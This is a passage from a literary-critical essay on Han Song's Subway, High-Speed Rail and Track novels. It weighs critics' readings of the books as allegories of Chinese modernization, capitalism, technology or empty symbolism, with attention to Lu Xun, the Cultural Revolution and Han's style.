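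In an essay that Huang quotes, Song argues that the magazine links the characters' search to China's intellectual life over the previous thirty years, and that some tradition of independent thought survives underground. That interpretation is generous, because the characters keep the magazine but none of them seems able to read it as a magazine. Song's essay itself appeared in the ninth issue of *Dushu* in 2011.

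The letter C changes more between the books. In *Subway* it is chiefly a brand. In *High-Speed Rail* the police wear it on their armbands. It is also printed, very large, on an erect penis, and carved into the back of a head like a farmer's mark on livestock. The American in *Subway* gives four meanings for the letter, and the first, "control", fits *High-Speed Rail* best.

Huang adds that characters recur across the three novels, but gives only phrases and images as examples. Whether this makes the books a trilogy depends on how much continuity one expects. Huang calls them the "Track trilogy", after the last volume, but the author's note to Han's 2022 essay uses "trilogy" only for *Hospital* and its sequels, and lists *Subway*, *High-Speed Rail* and *Track* as separate novels.

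## Are the books allegories of China's modernization, of technology, or of neither?

In his preface to *Subway*, Han invites readers to see the trains as a picture of modern China, and most critics have done so. Nearly all of them write only about that novel, so interpretations of the trilogy are mostly based on its first volume. Song and Ren don't discuss the other two volumes, Ni concentrates on the *Subway* stories, and Lien compares those stories with some of Han's short fiction. Of these critics, only Huang quotes from all three volumes, but only briefly.

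### A ghostly China

In 2013 Jia Liyuan, a critic who also publishes science fiction under the name Fei Dao, gave the national reading its best-known label, "Gloomy China" (*guimei Zhongguo*, literally closer to "ghostly China"). As Huang summarises the argument, Han continues the cultural criticism of Lu Xun and the May Fourth movement, the writers and students who wanted to replace inherited custom with science and democracy around 1919. Han puts something grotesque into an everyday scene so that readers notice how absurd the scene already was. Ghosts also let him portray experiences that Chinese writers are not allowed to mention or cannot explain. Jia describes the result as a growing monster, bred from modern technology and a supposedly five-thousand-year-old "Eastern" logic, so he blames Chinese tradition as well as technology.

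The people of S City largely fit Jia's account. Most keep quiet about the coming disaster, pretend it has nothing to do with them, and privately plan their escape.

Carlos Rojas's 2018 article "Han Song and the Dream of Reason" adds a political history of the train. Karl Marx wrote in 1850 that revolutions are the locomotives of history. According to Huang, Rojas points out that Lenin and Trotsky applied the image to war, and that Mao later used it for revolution. The image of a locomotive pulling everybody the same way, whether or not they want to go, suits "Alarm", where nobody can get off, and suits "Heaven", with its blind captain, even better. But it does not fit Han's passengers, who start from the same platform and end up with dozens of different histories instead of sharing one, as Marx's passengers do.

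Jameson made a much broader claim than either critic. In 1986 he wrote that all third-world texts are national allegories, and his main Chinese example was Lu Xun. The Marxist critic Aijaz Ahmad objected the following year that nobody had read enough of these literatures to say so, that the term "third world" defines countries by what colonizers did to them, and that American novels such as Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* are just as allegorical.

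Ahmad was attacking a general rule, so his objection leaves room for an author who, like Han, says he is writing about his nation. It is still a useful check on readings of particular scenes. In a passage Lien translates, Lao Wang wonders whether he will take the subway after he retires, and then whether people take it after they die. An old clerk in Osaka or Chicago might wonder the same thing, and a critic who treats Lao Wang as a symbol of China overlooks his fear, as an old man, of stopping work.

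### The Cultural Revolution and two French philosophers

In the 1997 printing of "Last Subway", Han mentions an epoch-making day and adds that the Cultural Revolution began soon afterwards. In the novel he calls the period the sleepwalking era. Lao Wang remembers walking into the street in his sleep and seeing young people in green hammer iron nails into the heads of bound, kneeling old men. Lien connects the green uniforms with the soldiers who built Beijing's subway and the nails with the violence of the Cultural Revolution. Red Guards also wore green, so the uniforms may allude to both groups.

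Han probably didn't need to drop the phrase out of caution. Xinhua's own publisher printed the plain words in 1997, and Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* named the Cultural Revolution in 2008, although the Chinese book edition moved those scenes away from the opening. Huang thinks Han dropped the phrase to suggest that campaigns to remake people's minds have not ended.

Han's 2002 story "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", which was not yet in print when Song described it in 2016, supports this. In the story, the entire population works, studies and shops while asleep, controlled by a signal hidden in the evening television news, and this explains the economic boom. A senior leader boasts that sleepwalking has woken up 1.3 billion Chinese. So Han had already used the word "sleepwalking" for the market era before he applied it to the Mao years.

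The nails also spread to "Symbols", where they are the speciality of "mass organizations" in the sleepwalking years, and to "Ruins", set five centuries later. There, one of humanity's descendants weeps and cries out for an older history and a more brilliant culture, and this time it is old people in the party who kill the speaker, using a small axe to drive in the nail. Han also wrote in 2000 of Falun Gong, the spiritual movement that the government had banned the year before, putting nails into people's heads. Huang takes the nail to mean the loss of an independent self, which fits all these cases. The 1997 sentence, however, tied Lao Wang's memories to a particular crime in Chinese history, and after the revision only readers of the novel who already know about it will make the connection.

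The other revision, which renames the all-female tribe in "Heaven" after Jacques Derrida instead of Althusser, is weaker evidence. Althusser argued that a society lasts by reproducing its workers and their beliefs as well as its goods. This fits a tribe preoccupied with breeding, and Huang detects a complaint about the one-child policy. Derrida's *Specters of Marx* attacked the idea that capitalism had won for good, so Huang suggests that the new name makes capitalism the target of the satire.

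Han never explained the change, as Huang admits. The tribe keeps all its customs when one French philosopher replaces the other, so neither name can mean very much. Both look like jokes about Chinese intellectuals' taste for French theory, especially as the women take their "philosophy of reproduction" from *Dushu*. The custom of killing baby boys is better evidence of a reference to the one-child policy. Under that policy, families who wanted a son sometimes aborted or abandoned girls, and Han reverses the preference.

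### Cola, old street names and ghosts

Huang argues that the main target of *Subway* is Western modernity, and capitalism above all. Coca-Cola returned to China in 1979 as a luxury for guests at big hotels, and later acquired local factories and a Chinese imitator. In "Last Train" Han uses the real brand name, and his dwarfs bottle the passengers like goods on a production line. In "Symbols" the product has become the C drink, advertised as a sweet spring that washes the heart. When a farmer turns into a creature with huge eyes and a smooth body, Han writes that he looks very *kele*, which means both "comical" and "cola" in Chinese. C has four official meanings, and Huang adds capitalism as a fifth, which nobody in the novel mentions.

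Yet Han mocks Chinese political language in the same scenes. The American who explains the letter says that its meaning has been greatly expanded to suit "our national conditions". Chinese officials use this phrase to explain why a foreign idea must be changed before China can adopt it, so "our" is odd coming from an American. In "Heaven", tribes push into the tunnels under a slogan about breaking through all resistance and advancing in depth, which could have come from a party newspaper. Huang partly allows for this by suggesting that S City's mysterious "experiment" stands for a capitalist economy under a socialist government. If so, Han's target is a Chinese hybrid that is only partly Western.

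The station names make a stronger case:

- One commemorates Edward Pearce, who chaired the council of Shanghai's International Settlement and opposed letting Chinese people sit on it.
- Another commemorates Louis Froc, a French Jesuit who ran the city's observatory and whom people called Father Typhoon. Advertisements for the C drink cover this station.
- A third is the old name of Nanjing East Road in the British concession.
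- The first stop on the journey refers to a road that Huang connects with a British shipyard of 1865.

Shanghai's streets no longer have these names, so Han must have restored them deliberately. Huang interprets the journey as a tour of the skills foreigners used to begin modernizing the city, and the rubble at the end as a judgement on them. But the travellers seem to be back at the first station by then, so Han could also be judging everything people have done there since.

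Another scene makes it hard to see the Chinese only as victims. After a dam bursts, the winged people hunt porpoises in the flood and eat their brains, though nobody forces them to. The porpoises have the faces of Socrates, Shakespeare, Newton, Freud, George Washington and others. The winged people suffer as they eat, but they also enjoy it.

Huang contrasts all this with a Chinese resource, the old ghost stories called zhiguai. Official culture has favoured realism in literature and materialism in philosophy, so writing about ghosts lets Han depart from both. Han wrote in 2000 that Chinese culture naturally leans towards mysticism, and complained that a fashion for scientific correctness was limiting writers' imaginations.

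But the ghosts in "Symbols" are not purely Chinese. Han writes that the changed beings first appeared in the West and spread east, which helps Huang's argument, but he then describes them through Kajio's Japanese story. That story opens with a quotation from *Kwaidan*, Japanese tales that Lafcadio Hearn, a Western writer, retold in English. The butterflies owe something to Pound, an American whose metro poem imitates Japanese haiku. Huang concedes that nobody can separate China from the West in this novel, and I doubt anyone can do so with its ghosts.

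Lien is more cautious about reading the novel as a critique of capitalism. She notes that the characters forget what their rusting crucifixes mean, while the cola logo and a strangely feminine version of the film star Chow Yun-fat become almost divine. Some characters suspect the cola company of causing their troubles, but Han never confirms it, and Lien adds that his postscript does not go as far as criticizing capitalism.

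### People remade by their machines

The same postscript, which Lien cites from a 2020 edition, does support reading the novel as an allegory of technology. In it, Han calls *Subway* a "cautionary tale" about the hidden dangers of railways and mentions the Wenzhou crash. The crash happened after the book came out, so it can't have been the original subject, but Han was evidently content for people to take the novel as a warning.

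Ren thinks that technology has advanced faster than people's ability to live with it, and that the novel's bodily changes show the result. He connects them with Lu Xun's "Diary of a Madman" (1918), whose narrator becomes convinced that everyone around him eats human flesh. Lu Xun used cannibalism to represent what traditional morality does to people. In Ren's reading, the generations now consume each other, as a society in a hurry replaces whoever cannot keep up. Lu Xun also wrote with disgust about crowds that gather to watch an execution. Ren considers modern onlookers worse, because they stare at the technology and no longer look at people at all.

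The passengers who crowd around the energy converter fit this description well, but the generational conflict fits it less well. Lao Wang himself adored nuclear technology when he was young, and the old people do the hammering in "Ruins", so Han seems to think anyone may be on either side.

Ren concludes that Han wants a return to enlightenment, in Kant's sense of people learning to use their own reason, and that subways should be places where everyone can live with dignity. Han gives little sign of sharing this humane view. In *Manifesto of the Imagination*, his 2000 essay collection, he complained that Lu Xun's generation had put a "shackle" on Chinese science fiction by giving it the job of educating the nation.

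"Last Train" also looks like a bitter answer to Lu Xun's most famous image of enlightenment. In 1922 Lu Xun imagined a windowless iron house full of sleepers who would soon suffocate, and asked whether it would be kind to wake them. He decided that if a few woke up, there was some hope of breaking the house open. Lao Wang is awake in an iron carriage full of sleepers, but the one he tries to wake has no solid body, so either there is nobody left to enlighten or he has no means of doing it.

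In *Envisioning Posthuman Existence in Han Song's 'Subway'*, Ni connects the nation with technology. She sees in the stories a Chinese modernization marked by an obsession with progress and the lingering influence of social Darwinism, the idea that peoples must compete and the weak will die out. Chinese reformers adopted this idea in the 1890s to explain why their country was losing wars. Its influence would explain why Han so often expresses the national fear of falling behind through changes of species. Ni also compares the passengers' numbness to how people today respond to environmental crises, with a mixture of terror and indifference. The comparison fits Lao Wang, who looks into what he saw for a while and then goes back to his routine, but not Kaka, who goes looking for an answer.

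Lien reads the lack of a solution as serving an ecological purpose. In two recent Chinese films set in a future of scarce resources, soldiers defeat the threat and everybody still has enough to eat, which weakens the warning. Han offers no such reassurance, and little comfort to anyone who puts humans first. When Xiaowu's party climbs out of the tunnels, S City is in ruins and the air is clean for the first time, and they are delighted to be able to breathe.

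Lien holds that the novel offers no convenient way to assign blame, yet she also traces the disaster to the building of the subway. If the building of the subway did cause the disaster, the novel can serve as a warning about what people build. Without a known cause, it can make readers uneasy but can hardly give them an idea of what to stop doing.

### "A heap of symbols"

Song begins by claiming that realism in China leaves out part of reality, which science fiction can show. He draws on the critic Seo-Young Chu, who argues that science fiction makes metaphors literally true to represent things that are real but hard to grasp. For example, where a realist might compare commuters to specimens, somebody in *Subway* puts them in jars. So far, Song's argument is compatible with every reading above.

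Song goes further and suggests that *Subway* may undermine its own attempt to grasp reality, because its finely made symbols point to nothing. Han's short story "The Fear of Seeing" (2002) illustrates this idea. A baby is born with ten eyes in its forehead, and a scientist connects its brain to a screen so that the parents can see what it sees. The screen shows grey fog. The scientist concludes that the fog is the real world and that the familiar room is the illusion.

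Han himself supplies good evidence for this. In "Symbols" he writes that the winged things on the platform are a heap of symbols, not creatures. Lien points to a vehicle in the same part that characters take first for a railway engine, then a jumbo jet, then a spaceship. From then on the narrator calls it all three, with slashes between the words.

Lao Wang's maze of forms may remind readers of Kafka's *The Trial*, which Han had not yet read. The one Kafka story he did know, "The Metamorphosis", differs from his novel in how much changes. Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect and worries about having missed his train, but his family and employer stay as they were, so readers can measure what has happened to him. In Han's novel everything changes at once, so readers have nothing to measure the changes against.

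The most pointed example is Xiaowu's reversal of "save the children". Lu Xun's madman has given up on everyone else but hopes that some children have not yet eaten human flesh, so his plea assumes the next generation could be better. When Xiaowu makes the plea, laughter answers him, strikes an invisible shore and comes back as an obscene echo. He sees the eyes of hundreds of millions of children, male and female, Eastern and Western, like those of animals that have just drunk blood. The mixture of East and West matters because Huang finds in the novel something like Lu Xun's hope that China could combine the modern with the ancient and found a new culture. In Han's novel, the fusion has produced a new species with no interest in helping.

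This scene also shows the limit of Song's argument. It shocks because readers recognise Lu Xun's sentence and know what hopes people attached to it. If it referred to nothing, it would only be strange. Song doesn't always treat the symbols as empty either. He takes S City for Shanghai and suggests that Xiaowu's amnesia expresses the cultural forgetting of the 1990s. The allegory seems to me clear in "Last Train" and fairly clear in "Alarm". From "Symbols" onwards, Han supplies so many possible meanings that no single one can account for the story.

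### Only adjectives

In June 2011 the critic Zhang Dinghao complained in a Shanghai book weekly that he could find no living people or events in *Subway*, only "adjectives, adjectives, adjectives". Huang quotes his political explanation, that Han grew up under the rule of "red" adjectives, those of Maoist propaganda, and rebelled by using "black" ones. If Zhang is right, Han's style reproduces the habit of mind that the national allegory is supposed to attack.

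Jia has similar complaints, but he also offers a defence. He says the characters talk past each other as no ordinary people do, as if "Gloomy China" had twisted even their words. Han told Cigarini that "form is content", but elsewhere he has admitted that he can't stop gluing images together clumsily and that this may weary or even hurt his readers.

Han's revisions are a better defence of his prose than "form is content", which would excuse any amount of bad writing about a bad world. In the 1997 text of "Last Subway", the train comes to a smooth stop, the doors open mechanically as usual, and people file in. In the novel, the platform is like a giant tomb, the air has the chill of a coffin, and the waiting passengers resemble gravestones on a moor. Han had already written the scene plainly and added the adjectives later, at least in this part, so haste alone doesn't explain them.

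Huang's comparison with classical landscape writing explains only part of the style. The description of the dead families in "Ruins" has a classical rhythm, but some of its vocabulary is modern. Han compares the families to oil paintings just taken down for sale, in excellent condition and of superior quality. These are stock phrases that a dealer might use in a catalogue, but they serve a purpose here because they present the dead as merchandise.
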